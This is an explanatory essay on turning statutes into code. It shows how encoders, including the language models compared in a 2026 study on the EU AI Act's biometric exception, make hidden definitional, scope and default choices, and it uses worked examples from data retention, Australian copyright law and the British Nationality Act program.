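# Hidden interpretive choices in machine-readable law

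## What it means to turn a statute into code

Machine-readable law is legislation in a form that a computer can run. Governments want it because officials already use software to handle many tax, benefit and permit cases, and the software can't apply a statute until somebody translates it. The translated version of a legal provision, which researchers call an encoding or a formalization, takes the form of rules, a formula or a decision tree. Its writer, the encoder, may be a lawyer, a programmer or, more recently, a language model.

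Statutes leave many questions open. A legislature can pass a sentence with an unclear word or a missing "or", and nobody may notice until a case depends on it and an official or a judge has to argue for one reading. A program must produce a result for every combination of facts from its first day in use, so the encoder picks a reading in advance, sometimes without noticing that another was possible.

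### Atoms, operators and verdicts

Take a library whose rules let people borrow books if they hold a card and owe no fine. An encoder would start by picking out the atoms, the single conditions that serve as basic inputs and are usually either true or false. Here there are two, "holds a card" and "owes a fine". Operators then join the atoms. AND gives true when both of its parts are true, OR gives true when at least one of them is, and NOT swaps true and false. The library's rule becomes:

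`card AND NOT fine`

A programmer might prefer an equivalent if-then rule (if the person holds a card and does not owe a fine, then the person may borrow). For each person, the program takes the two facts and returns a verdict, the legal result for those facts.

Longer provisions are easier to follow as a tree. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026), a study of encodings by language models, puts the legal consequence at the root, an operator at every fork and the atoms at the tips. Someone enters true or false at each tip, the operators combine the values, and the value that reaches the root is the verdict. The trees follow the steps a legal expert would take in checking a case rather than the grammar of the statute, so they can include material from outside the text. In the example included in the models' instructions, a good tree for theft has a branch for "taking",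 and under it a node for another person's custody, although the word "custody" does not appear in the statute.

Adding that node takes legal knowledge and sometimes an interpretive choice, which is a decision between readings of the law that the text alone does not settle. Vernie and Grabmair hold that any encoding involves such choices. Even the plain library rule can require one. Suppose a borrower returns a late book and wants to borrow another a minute later, before the library has issued a bill. If the program fills in the atom from the billing database, the encoder has decided that the borrower does not yet owe a fine, but nothing in the formula shows that a choice was made.

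### A rule with a missing "or"

Vernie and Grabmair constructed a short provision on data retention by hand and left it ambiguous on purpose. Its opening paragraph lets a controller (the organisation responsible for the data) keep personal data where a legal basis exists "and no ground for deletion applies". The next paragraph requires deletion "if", and then lists two items:

- (a) the retention period in the controller's own schedule has expired;
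- (b) the person whom the data concerns has requested erasure.

A semicolon separates the items. There is no "and" and no "or".

Let *b* stand for "a legal basis exists", *p* for "the period has expired" and *e* for "the person has requested erasure". The verdict is "keep" if the controller may retain the data and "delete" if it may not. Encoding A takes either item as enough to require deletion, while encoding B requires deletion only when both are present:

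- Encoding A: `b AND NOT (p OR e)`
- Encoding B: `b AND NOT (p AND e)`

Three atoms with two values each give eight possible combinations.

| Legal basis (*b*) | Period expired (*p*) | Erasure requested (*e*) | Encoding A | Encoding B | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | delete | delete | yes |
| no | no | yes | delete | delete | yes |
| no | yes | no | delete | delete | yes |
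| no | yes | yes | delete | delete | yes |
| yes | no | no | keep | keep | yes |
| yes | no | yes | delete | keep | **no** |
| yes | yes | no | delete | keep | **no** |
| yes | yes | yes | delete | delete | yes |

Without a legal basis the semicolon makes no difference, since the controller may not keep the data on either reading. With a legal basis, the encodings agree when both items of the list are present or neither is, and disagree in the two rows where only one is. Each of these two rows is an edge case, a minimal set of facts on which two encodings of the same provision return opposite verdicts. "Minimal" means that every fact in the set is needed. A legal basis and an expired period are not enough, for example, because A and B agree if the person has also requested erasure. A table is enough to find edge cases among three atoms, but larger provisions need a computer search.

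Vernie and Grabmair illustrate the disagreement with a hospital that has a patient's treatment records and a statutory basis for holding them. The retention period in the hospital's schedule ended last month, and the patient has never asked for erasure. Under encoding A, the hospital may no longer keep the records, while under encoding B it may keep them for as long as the legal basis lasts and the patient doesn't request erasure. In the other edge case, the patient requests erasure before the period ends. Encoding A then obliges the hospital to delete records that a later doctor might need, while under encoding B the request has no effect until the period ends.

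A lawyer could argue for encoding A from the phrase "no ground for deletion" in the opening paragraph, which suggests that each item on the list is a ground by itself and that one is enough. This is only a hint, because the list itself does not describe its items as grounds, and a statute on medical records might support the other reading. The finished formula contains none of this argument, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the encoder or the legislature supplied the `OR`.

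### Why looking sound is not enough

Vernie and Grabmair warn that a "sound-looking" encoding can still give an unjust verdict in a case its drafter did not foresee. An encoding looks sound when it runs, contains no contradiction, follows the statute's layout and passes the tests written for it. Encodings A and B both meet all these conditions, but at most one can be the right reading.

Both encodings run, as the table shows with a verdict in every cell, and neither contradicts itself by returning "keep" and "delete" for the same facts. But a formula can be consistent and still express the wrong rule. The layout doesn't show which encoding is right either. Both have a branch for the legal basis and a branch for deletion, and both list the expired period and the erasure request in the same order as the statute, so a reviewer comparing them with the text line by line would find nothing missing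 or misplaced. They differ only in one operator, at a point where the statute has just a semicolon.

Tests can expose a wrong reading, but only if the expected answers come from someone other than the encoder, such as a court or a lawyer who has not seen the code. Someone testing the retention rule would probably begin with the obvious cases: a controller with no legal basis, a controller with a legal basis and no reason to delete, and a controller whose period has expired and who has also received a request. Both encodings pass all of these, and A and B give the same answer in six of the eight rows. A thorough tester would also include the hospital, but if the encoder of B writes the expected answer, it will be "keep" and B will pass.

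### Who encodes law, and why

People wanted to write law in logical form long before the software that now applies it existed. In 1957 Layman Allen proposed in the *Yale Law Journal* that drafters use symbolic logic to break statutes into their smallest parts and make the connections between the parts explicit. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) retells one of his examples, a section of the American Uniform Sales Act on when a seller may rescind a sale. Allen divided it into six parts and counted eight possible readings. Readings multiply because a condition in ordinary English can work in one direction or in both. "The licence lapses unless the holder renews it" clearly means that a licence lapses without renewal. It is less clear whether it also means that a renewed licence will not lapse for some other reason. Each such condition doubles the number of readings, so three conditions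 give eight.

Ma and Wilson add that courts tended to adopt only one of the eight readings, because other sections of the statute supported it. An encoder who works from a single section therefore lacks the material that settles its meaning. Ma and Wilson also doubt that logic can do everything Allen hoped. It deals with syntactic ambiguity, where the structure of a sentence allows two or more logical readings, which drafters often create by accident. But uncertainty about what words mean is often deliberate, and rearranging the sentence will not remove it.

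In 1986 M. J. Sergot and five colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. It became the standard example of a statute written as a program, and the subject of a dispute over how such a program should treat the statute's words.

Rules as Code, the movement to publish official machine-readable versions of legislation, has brought the idea into government. Its supporters disagree about its purpose. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* compares their definitions. Mohun and Roberts, in a working paper for the OECD, expect "a fundamental transformation of the rulemaking process itself". Waddington more modestly wants code that people can trace back to the legislation, that adds no assumptions about procedure, and that helps human readers instead of deciding cases for them. De Sousa and Andrews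 want drafters to write the code and the text at the same time, so that each can influence the other.

Drafting text and code together helps with a provision like the retention rule, because a drafter who has to type either `AND` or `OR` will notice that only a semicolon joins (a) and (b), and can add the missing word before parliament votes on the bill. This isn't possible with a statute already in force. Waddington's standard is also harder to meet than it sounds, because any formula that returns a result must contain an operator that the legislature never wrote. Labels that mark (a) and (b) as items of a list add nothing to the law, but they can't produce a result.

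The harm a bad interpretive choice can do depends on how the code is used. Diver describes uses ranging from labels for searching legal documents to laws that a legislature issues as code and machines enforce automatically. Even code without legal force can affect people, as when a benefits calculator gives a wrong figure and everyone treats it as legally accurate.

Germany is about to try this on a large scale. On 19 November, Hesse (2026) reported in *Gesetze als Programmcode* that the conference of German digital ministers had approved a joint trial called "Law as Code". Federal, state and local authorities will take part in the three-year trial, which starts in early 2027, and the code will exist alongside the text of the laws. The plan came from the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation (BMDS) and the state of Thuringia, where a project has tested rule-based logic and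 AI on building permits since October 2025. The ministry says the Thuringian project has successfully checked several dozen applications. That is encouraging, but it is a small sample for finding the unusual case on which two readings of a building code would differ.

Schmid's *Law as Code* (2026), a set of slides by the ministry official responsible for the subject, argues that legal rules are essentially algorithms and that software developers now have to reconstruct them from the text, with heavy losses. Earlier slides by Schmid (2025) compared this work to reverse engineering and called the losses a "translation gap". The proposed solution is a single official reference in place of many separate translations. SPRIND, the federal innovation agency, has a similar aim. Its own *Law as Code* describes a legal infrastructure that the state would provide and that administrations, courts and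 businesses would share. In June 2026 the ministry invited bids for software to use in lawmaking. BMDS's *Rahmenvereinbarung über die Bereitstellung einer Software sowie begleitender Unterstützungsleistungen* (2026) provides for up to three suppliers, a term of 48 months and a ceiling of 4 million euros.

The idea of a translation gap fits some statutes better than others, because it depends on there being a definite algorithm behind the text that careful work would recover. The semicolon in the retention rule may not reflect one, if the drafters never thought about a patient who stays silent. A single official reference would at least prevent one hospital from running encoding A while the next runs encoding B, but it would also carry one encoder's choice into every authority that uses it.

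The trial has a safeguard. Hesse reports that human officials will still decide cases that involve discretion, while software may decide those that the rules settle clearly. But the retention rule gives officials no discretion, so cases under it would probably go to the software.

### Three kinds of choice

The retention rule has more than one gap. Before interpreting the semicolon, an encoder has to decide what counts as a request for erasure. This is a definitional choice, meaning an interpretive choice about what a legal word covers and which atoms represent it. In Vernie and Grabmair's example, encoding A represents the request with a single atom, while encoding B divides it into the channels through which a person can make one. If a patient tells a nurse to throw the file away, that may count as a request under A, depending on who assigns the atom's value, but may not under B if no channel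 fits. The table of eight rows cannot show this difference because it takes the value of *e* as given.

Supplying the missing connective is a scope choice, meaning a choice about which cases, times and other legal texts a rule covers, or how much of a sentence an exception or connective governs.

A default choice determines what the encoding concludes when a fact is missing, unproved or disputed, or when rules conflict. Suppose the hospital has lost its correspondence and cannot tell whether the patient ever sent a request. If the program enters "false" for any request it has no record of, the hospital may keep the file under encoding B after the period expires, even if the patient did ask.

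## Choices about what the words cover

Encoders decide what a term covers, such as what counts as a request for erasure, when they choose which atoms to create and how finely to split a concept. They also do so when they decide where a vague word stops applying, or treat a list that begins with "includes" as complete. Encoding the Australian Copyright Act 1968 calls for all of these decisions. In an Australian experiment, three legally trained people separately encoded parts of the Act, and their versions show how far such decisions can diverge.

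### Choosing the atoms

Section 40 of the Act permits a "fair dealing" with a work for research or study. A student who photocopies a chapter, for example, does not infringe copyright if the copying is fair. Subsection (2) lists five matters "to which regard shall be had" in deciding whether it is, including the nature of the work and the effect of the copying on the market for it.

"The nature of the work" cannot be true or false, so it can't serve as an atom. An encoder could create the atom "the nature of the work favours the student", but would then need a rule for weighing the five matters against each other, which the Act does not supply. The atom could instead be "the decision-maker has considered the nature of the work". This fits the word "shall" better, since lawyers read "shall" here as placing a duty on the decision-maker. One of the three encoders left the duty out and entered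 the matters as ordinary atoms. A program built that way could not detect that an official had ignored the market.

### How finely to split a concept

One encoder represented "research or study" with a single atom. Another used separate atoms for research and study and split them further, for instance by whether someone was lecturing or teaching. In *De Garis v Neville Jeffress Pidler*, an Australian court had considered separately whether the disputed activities were research and whether they were study. This favours using two atoms, but less strongly than it might seem, because a single atom gives the same verdict as `research OR study` as long as whoever fills it in considers both tests.

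An official who answers a single question about "research or study" may not consider both words. Suppose a retired man copies maps of old tram lines because he enjoys learning about them. The official may picture a university and enter "no". If research and study are separate questions, the official has to consider whether learning for pleasure is study, and may well enter "yes". Separate atoms also let the encoder record a later judgment that narrows "research" without changing "study".

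Splitting a concept more finely can also do harm. To reconcile the versions, the research team proposed a linking rule under which any one of eight detailed atoms would establish the purpose of research or study. All eight refer to a course of study or research. Unless somebody reads "course" very loosely, the man with the tram maps satisfies none of them. If this were the only rule for establishing the purpose, he would lose a defence that section 40 arguably gives him, because the encoder's atoms do not cover the whole concept.

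### Vague words and ambiguous words

A word is ambiguous if it has two or more separate meanings, and vague if it is unclear where its boundary lies. If a hospital rule lets "a minister" visit patients at night, the word could mean a member of the clergy or a member of the government, and an encoder can write down both readings and pick one. If the rule lets "close friends" visit, the encoder has no short list of readings to pick from, because the line between close friends and other friends could fall almost anywhere. A single ruling can settle what "minister" means, but "close friends" may need interpreting again for the next visitor.

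Section 42 of the Copyright Act has a vague condition of this kind. Newspapers may make fair use of a work in reporting news if they give a "sufficient acknowledgement". The Act defines this as an acknowledgement that identifies the work "by its title or other description" and, in most cases, the author. Suppose a newspaper prints a stanza and credits it to a named poet's "latest poem", but the poet published two poems that week. The definition narrows the question, but somebody still has to judge whether "latest poem" identifies the work.

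In *Legal Expert Systems*, Popple (1990) describes the same difficulty with rules that encoders take from court decisions. An encoder can read the cases on an unclear word and add rules that define it, but those rules will probably contain unclear words of their own. The three encoders in the copyright experiment often stopped earlier and put an asterisk in an atom's description to show that a person had to interpret it, sometimes with a note to check the case law. The asterisk warns anyone who reads the code, but it doesn't help the person who receives the verdict unless the software displays the warning too.

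Legislators often choose vague words on purpose. Bench-Capon (1994), in *Legal Theory and Legal KBS*, recalls an example from a period at the British Department of Health and Social Security. A pension for married women required that they be incapable of paid work and of "a substantial amount of their normal household duties". By using the word "substantial", the drafters avoided the impossible task of defining household duties and gave adjudicators room to reach a just decision. In practice, adjudicators treated claimants very differently. A tribunal finally issued a definitive interpretation that was more generous than the government had intended, so the government had the law amended.

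An encoder who had translated "substantial" as "more than half" would have ended the variation on the first day. But the encoder would have chosen that threshold, rather than the legislature or the tribunal.

### Lists that begin with "includes"

A person can be liable for authorising someone else's infringement under section 36 of the Copyright Act. Under subsection (1A), the matters to take into account "include" the person's power to prevent the infringement, the relationship between the two people, and any reasonable steps taken to prevent or avoid it. A decision-maker must consider these three, but may also consider others that fit the subject and purpose of the Act.

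A shop might let customers use a disc copier and display a poster urging them to copy the latest films. A judge might give the poster a good deal of weight, even though it is not one of the three listed factors, which are a power to prevent copying, a relationship, and steps to avoid infringement. If the encoder has treated the list as complete, the program has only those three inputs, and an official has nowhere to enter the poster.

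The encoder could add a fourth input for "any other relevant matter". This keeps the list open, but the official then has to decide what is relevant. The encoder could also name the result "potential infringement" instead of "infringement", so that users don't mistake it for a final answer, but the shop owner would still have to ask someone else whether the poster makes the shop liable.

### When a proxy replaces the concept

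When a concept is hard to check, an encoder may replace it with a proxy, a fact that tends to accompany the concept and is easy to record. The program then tests only the proxy. Suppose a benefit rule pays a lower rate to people who are "living together as a couple", and the encoder represents this phrase with the atom "same address" because the benefit office already has everyone's address.

| People | Same address? | Program's verdict | Likely reading of the statute |
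|---|---|---|---|
| Married couple in one house | yes | couple | couple |
| Two strangers in different towns | no | not a couple | not a couple |
| Two flatmates who split the rent | yes | couple | not a couple |
| Married couple with a home in each of two cities, together every weekend | no | not a couple | arguably a couple |

An encoder would probably test the first two rows and see correct results. The flatmates lose money because they share a kitchen. The couple with two homes keeps the higher rate, although a lawyer could argue the case either way. Tightening the proxy by also requiring a joint bank account would stop the program from treating most flatmates as couples, but the couple with two homes would still fail the address test.

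Encoders can pick up proxies from the officials who apply the law. Bench-Capon and Coenen observe that the people who decide British social security claims don't habitually refer to the legislation, but use other materials ultimately based on it. An encoder who asks these officials how they recognise a couple may therefore record the office's rule of thumb as the law.

Australia's "robodebt" system used a proxy on a large scale. Louis de Koker describes it in *Comments on Cracking The Code* (Barnes, Casanovas and colleagues, 2020), a set of responses to the OECD's working paper on Rules as Code. The government calculated welfare debts from people's average fortnightly earnings instead of what they earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would be treated as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights without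 work. The government conceded in 2019 that this method was not valid. De Koker notes that robodebt was not a Rules as Code project, but an official encoding with the same proxy would make the same mistake.

Proxies are less dangerous when the program labels them as proxies. Bench-Capon imagines a benefit for people a judge considers deserving, where judges have so far found every widow deserving. An encoder may add a rule that widows are deserving, but must mark it as a generalisation from past cases, one the next judge is free to reject.

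### The British Nationality Act program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes an encoding that avoided proxies and left the Act's vague words unresolved. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The group had chosen the Act partly because it was too new for courts to have added any case law.

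Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a citizen if, at the time of the birth, their father or mother is a citizen or is settled there. The program works backwards from the conclusion that someone is a citizen. It takes the conditions of a citizenship rule and searches for other rules or stored facts that would establish each one. If it finds none, it prompts the user for the answer. In the published example, the user states that Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983 and that William is his father, then answers questions about William's status. The program concludes that Peter became a citizen at birth and can list the rules it used.

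These chains end in vague conditions, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English", which the Act does not define. The group assumed that such a condition holds and attached it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". They considered adding rules of thumb from earlier cases but chose to keep the simpler method.

The program nevertheless contains choices about how to define words that look plain. Its first version treated any father or mother as a parent. The group then reached a section under which a woman is the mother of all her children, but a man is the father only of his legitimate children. Under another section, a child can become legitimate if the parents later marry. Whether Peter has a father in the Act's sense can therefore depend on the date, so the encoders had to replace "is a parent of" with "is a parent of, on a given date" in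 every rule that used it.

In that case a later section settled the matter. Elsewhere the group had to supply an answer itself. For example, it assumed that a person who qualifies under section 1(1) becomes a citizen at birth, which the Act does not state.

Sergot and colleagues report less imprecision than they had expected, and say that the intended interpretation was usually easy to identify. This is weak evidence that the Act was clear, because they ran only a limited number of tests and an encoder who doesn't notice a second reading will not report an ambiguity.

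### Leith's objection

Philip Leith started a doctorate on legal expert systems, programs meant to give legal advice, in about 1981 and soon became one of their sharpest critics. *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith 2010) looks back on the dispute. Its basic objection to the Nationality Act program is that no rule is clear until somebody interprets it. Judges and officials interpret legislation in a social context, and Leith thinks an encoder who turns it into a formula without that context has "gutted" it. Leith also thinks many lawyers supported such projects because they had learned a simple, rule-centred view of law from the philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

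Whether the claim is true depends on what "interpret" means. In a wide sense, everyone who understands a sentence interprets it. The claim is then true of any text, and doesn't help an encoder find where mistakes are likely. In a narrower sense, to interpret a rule is to choose between readings that the text leaves open, and then the claim is too strong. For example, the Act came into force on 1 January 1983, and nobody needs to choose a reading to see that 3 May 1983 is later.

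Hart's position was more complex than the one Leith's lawyers took from it. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart accepts that there are plain cases: "If anything is a vehicle a motor-car is one". But somebody still has to classify situations, because they do not come labelled as instances of a rule.

Leith's objection is strongest for words like "father", which seem as plain as a date until the encoder has read the rest of the Act. Robert Moles, another critic, went further. Popple reports that Moles held every legal concept to have open texture, meaning that an unforeseen case can make even a seemingly clear word unclear. On this view, a programmer can't treat "corporation" or "dividend" as a simple fact, because each is the product of complex legal analysis.

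Jeffrey Barnes takes a more moderate view in the comments by Barnes and colleagues. He accepts that careful drafting can reduce doubts about a statute, though never remove them all, but he warns against overstating the room for interpretation. He cites the High Court of Australia's remark that the legal meaning of a provision is "ordinarily" its grammatical meaning. Programmers will probably encode that meaning, so on the Court's view they will usually be right. But a program that does so will also apply the grammatical meaning to people whose cases are exceptions, and its results for them will look as certain as any others.

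Leith also objects to the logic itself. Logicians dispute whether the formal "if ... then" matches the English one, and Leith complains that the Prolog group never defended using the formal version. This seems a smaller problem because, as Bench-Capon explains, a rule in such a program only permits inferring a conclusion from certain conditions and doesn't depend on a general theory of English conditionals.

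Critics also complain that researchers used law as a test bed for logic programming and built systems that nobody used. Bench-Capon and Coenen agree that the Nationality Act project was primarily a demonstration of logic programming. But it was never meant to become a working system, so its lack of users is no evidence about whether the Act was encoded correctly.

### Leaving the word to the user

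Bench-Capon's defence of rule-based programs, written in reply to Moles, also answers much of Leith's objection. Bench-Capon starts with an extreme case, a benefit that a judge may award to anyone who seems deserving. Even this can be written as a rule that awards the benefit if the claimant seems deserving to the judge. The legislature may then add that claimants must be over 65 and resident in the United Kingdom. Each of these conditions still needs the judge's agreement, even though they look clear-cut, so a fully explicit program would state that *the judge holds* that the claimant is over 65, and likewise for every other condition.

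On this account the program sets out one reading of the law and leaves the decisions to people. A judge who uses it makes a separate legal decision with every answer they give. A claimant's adviser can only predict what the judge would decide, and an advocate has to persuade the judge. Bench-Capon wants programs to show where each rule comes from, so that users can reject the rules they don't accept. Bench-Capon means this defence for later systems, and concedes that the criticism of the original Nationality Act program may be fair.

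To state a reading openly, an encoder has to publish the code and also record the rejected reading alongside the chosen one. Sergot and colleagues kept their rules close to the wording of the Act, which they thought would increase confidence in the program's accuracy. But readers can't tell from the final rule about parents that an earlier version of the program had a different rule, or why the encoders changed it.

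When a program leaves vague words to the user, the user chooses what they cover. Suppose an applicant for citizenship committed a theft at 19 and is now 45. If one official enters that the applicant is of good character and another enters the opposite, the same program returns opposite verdicts. Popple considers this approach satisfactory only if the user is a legal expert, who would then have less need of the program. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, adds in its assessment *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* that users' answers may differ from a court's.

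The encoder also makes part of the choice by deciding which words are vague enough to leave open and how to phrase the question. "Is the applicant of good character?" and "Does the applicant have a criminal record?" will produce different answers, and the second is a proxy for the first. A conditional verdict only postpones the problem, because an office that has to grant or refuse an application must eventually decide whether the condition is met.

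Leaving a decision to a person works better when the statute names who should make it. One clause of the Nationality Act allows the Secretary of State, in special circumstances, to treat a limit of twelve months as six years. Sergot and colleagues wrote one rule for the ordinary limit and another that applies only if the Secretary of State, the person Parliament chose, has decided to extend it. If a program simply asks its user whether an applicant is of good character, the decision falls to whoever is using the program.

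## Choices about how far a rule reaches

Two encoders can agree on what every word in a provision covers and still write encodings that give opposite answers, because they made different scope choices, or choices about how far the rule reaches. Some scope choices are about how much of the sentence an "and", an "or", an "unless" or an exception governs. Others are about which other provisions, official guidance and court decisions to read together with the provision. Scope choices can also be about time, since a rule may apply only from a certain date, or may count things by the week, month or year.

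### Where the brackets go

Suppose a swimming pool gives free entry to "students and pensioners with a city card". The words are plain, but the sentence has a syntactic ambiguity, because its structure allows two logical readings:

- `student OR (pensioner AND card)`
- `(student OR pensioner) AND card`

The "and" between students and pensioners becomes `OR` because a visitor only needs to belong to one group. A student without a card gets in free under the first formula and pays under the second. The sign at the pool has no brackets, so the encoder has to add them to the formula.

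Longer sentences allow more readings. The formula `a AND b OR c AND d` can be bracketed in five ways, two of which are logically equivalent, so it can express four different rules. An encoder who leaves the brackets out still makes a choice, because most programming languages apply `AND` before `OR` and will run the formula as `(a AND b) OR (c AND d)`.

Ambiguous conditions can multiply the readings too. Layman Allen counted eight for one section of the Uniform Sales Act. In 1957 Allen also tried to prove that a formalised version of part of the US Internal Revenue Code was equivalent to the law itself. Vernie and Grabmair describe the proof as a truth table that Allen drew up by hand to list every combination of facts. But a truth table can only compare formulas, so Allen first had to turn the tax provision into one, and the table couldn't show that this formula had the structure Congress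 intended.

### An exception for the police

Article 5(1)(g) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that sort individual people by their biometric data, such as face shape, to infer certain sensitive facts about them, including race, religion, politics and sexual orientation. The ban has an exception for "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The dispute is about whether "lawfully acquired" also applies to the biometric data in the second phrase.

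On the broad reading, law-enforcement categorisation is exempt on its own, however the police got the data. On the narrow reading, it is exempt only if the data were also lawfully acquired. Let `race` stand for all the conditions of the ban, `labels` for labelling or filtering a dataset, `lawful` for lawfully acquired data, and `police` for categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The Act bans a system when the formula gives true:

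- Broad reading: `race AND NOT ((labels AND lawful) OR police)`
- Narrow reading: `race AND NOT (lawful AND (labels OR police))`

The grammar slightly favours the broad reading. "Lawfully acquired" describes the datasets that someone labels or filters, while "categorizing" has its own object, "biometric data", without that condition. But the broad reading would oddly require a company that only labels photos to have acquired them lawfully, while allowing a police force to sort people by race using photos it had no right to hold. A defender of the broad reading could reply that other laws already regulate how the police collect data, so the AI Act did not need to repeat the condition.

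Vernie and Grabmair came across this dispute when they compared nine language models' encodings of Article 5. Their test case is a fictional company, SecureBio, which sells national police forces a system that infers people's race from their facial geometry. The system does not label or filter lawfully acquired datasets. SecureBio also markets it to forensic pathologists for medical reasons, but this shouldn't affect the verdict, because the Act's exception for medical reasons belongs to point (f), a separate ban on emotion recognition at work and in education.

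Under the broad formula, `police` is true, so the exception applies and SecureBio may sell its system. The encodings by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 gave this verdict. Under those by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3, the Act bans the system. The ninth model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote an encoding without the relevant fork. Each model encoded the article only once, so another attempt might have changed the count. The even split is good evidence that the sentence supports two readings, but weak evidence of how many lawyers would choose each.

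Under the narrow formula, the result for SecureBio depends on `lawful`, because `labels` is false and `police` is true. The scenario doesn't specify how the police acquired the data, so the result can't be determined. If they acquired it lawfully, the system is exempt under both formulas. The formulas disagree only when police use unlawfully acquired data.

So it is not obvious how four encodings produced a ban. Vernie and Grabmair explain that these models required lawful acquisition as well as law enforcement. Their diagram of Claude's encoding suggests a stricter rule, in which the exception applies only if all of its conditions hold, whereas in Gemini's encoding any one of them is enough. If the conditions Claude joined with `AND` include labelling or filtering, its encoding bans SecureBio's system even if the police acquired every photo lawfully, because the scenario rules out labelling.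 A legal expert who reviews only the scenario and the two verdicts would probably not notice this difference.

### The Commission's reading and a contrary one

*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, from February 2025, treats the clause as a single exception for lawfully acquired datasets, with law enforcement as one example. The Commission cites recital 30, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the Act, where the phrase "acquired in line with Union or national law" follows "labelling, filtering or categorisation" and covers all three. This supports the narrow reading.

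The guidelines give examples from inside and outside police work. Investigators may filter a dataset suspected of containing child sexual abuse material by features such as eye colour or scars to help identify victims. A developer may label biometric data so that a recruitment algorithm doesn't disadvantage members of an ethnic group. Doctors may sort images of patients by skin colour to help diagnose cancer.

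None of these examples is much like SecureBio. The guidelines first exempt the "categorisation" of lawfully acquired datasets, but later paragraphs mention only labelling and filtering. A police force that infers each suspect's race from lawfully acquired photos could cite the first passage in its defence. An opponent could cite the later paragraphs and add that recital 30's example is sorting images by hair or eye colour, which is very different from inferring race.

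AlgorithmWatch's *Upcoming Commission Guidelines on the AI Act Implementation*, a joint statement that 21 civil-society organisations signed before the guidelines came out, argues that the exception for labelling and filtering applies only in law enforcement. The Commission's consultation text had suggested that these were permissible in law enforcement "among others", which the signatories called wrong. They read the closing phrase "in the area of law enforcement" as applying to the text on both sides of the "or", so that it also limits labelling and filtering.

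Vernie and Grabmair cite this statement as support for a narrower reading of the exception. The statement is narrower about who may use the exception, but it doesn't cover whether the police need lawfully acquired data. The table applies each reading to four uses of a system that infers race.

| Use | Broad reading | Narrow reading | AlgorithmWatch's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police label lawfully acquired photos | exempt | exempt | exempt |
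| Police categorise suspects from lawfully acquired photos | exempt | exempt | not addressed |
| Police categorise suspects from unlawfully acquired photos | exempt | banned | not addressed |
| A company labels lawfully acquired photos to correct bias in a recruitment program | exempt | exempt | banned |

AlgorithmWatch and its partners call the Act's text "clear" on this point, which seems too strong. A closing phrase can apply to a whole list or only to its last item, as with the city card at the swimming pool. Recital 30 also weakens their reading, because it mentions law enforcement only as an example. But their reading can still be defended, because a recital explains an article and can't replace its wording.

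The guidelines do not end the dispute either. They are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The legislature could have clarified the sentence when it amended the Act in July 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not reword point (g). It added two bans to Article 5(1), on AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material.

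### Which texts the encoder reads

Recital 30 answers the question about lawful acquisition fairly directly, but Vernie and Grabmair gave the nine models only the article, without recitals, related articles, guidelines or case law. They did tell the models to use their knowledge of EU law, so a model may have drawn on the recital from its training, though the finished encoding wouldn't show whether it had.

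*Digital Distortions arising when Encoding Regulation* (Huggins, Witt and Burdon, 2024) compares the choice of source texts to the scale of a map. The idea is borrowed from the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos, who likened laws to maps because both give only one representation of social reality. A map of a whole country leaves out footpaths, so a walker who relies on it may conclude there is no way across a hill. Likewise, an encoder who reads only Article 5 may conclude that nothing settles the meaning of "lawfully acquired".

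Huggins and colleagues call such misalignments between a rule and its encoding "digital distortions", and name three other sources of them. Projection, a mapmaking term for flattening a round earth onto paper, refers to the conflict between a computer's logic and the way lawyers interpret rules. Symbolisation refers to the way a coding language makes some features of the law more prominent than others. Orientation covers the purpose of the encoding, the needs of its users and the views of its writers.

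They tried the idea on the ePayments Code, a voluntary Australian code of conduct for electronic payments such as cash withdrawals and card purchases. Their encoding worked mainly for its intended purpose of informing consumers, and they concluded that other uses would require changes. Because they were demonstrating their own theory, the exercise shows that the map terms can describe an encoder's choices, but not that the terms help encoders make fewer mistakes.

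Adding a legal text to an encoding is also unlike switching to a more detailed map, because the encoder may have to reverse a verdict, not just add detail. Texts also differ in authority. If an encoder turns the Commission's non-binding guidelines into a formula alongside the Act, the program gives them the same force as legislation.

Definitions are the easiest texts to miss, because a provision can depend on one without referring to it. The ban in Article 5(1)(g) applies to a "biometric categorisation system", which Article 3(40) defines. The definition excludes a system that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. The European Commission's example is an online shop's filter that categorises customers' faces so that they can preview a product on themselves. An encoder who has read only Article 5 might create the atom "sorts people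 by their biometric data", which the filter would satisfy. The Commission contrasts the filter with a system that guesses people's politics from their photos on a social network to send them targeted political messages. The ban still applies to that system because, although it may be ancillary to advertising, it isn't strictly necessary for technical reasons.

Vernie and Grabmair instructed the model to resolve an article's references to other parts of the text it had been given, but to enter references to other laws as atoms without encoding those laws. This keeps an encoding to a manageable size, but whoever fills in the atom then has to read and interpret the other law. They also selected provisions that don't refer extensively to other law, so missing cross-references probably cause more trouble in ordinary legislation than they did in the study.

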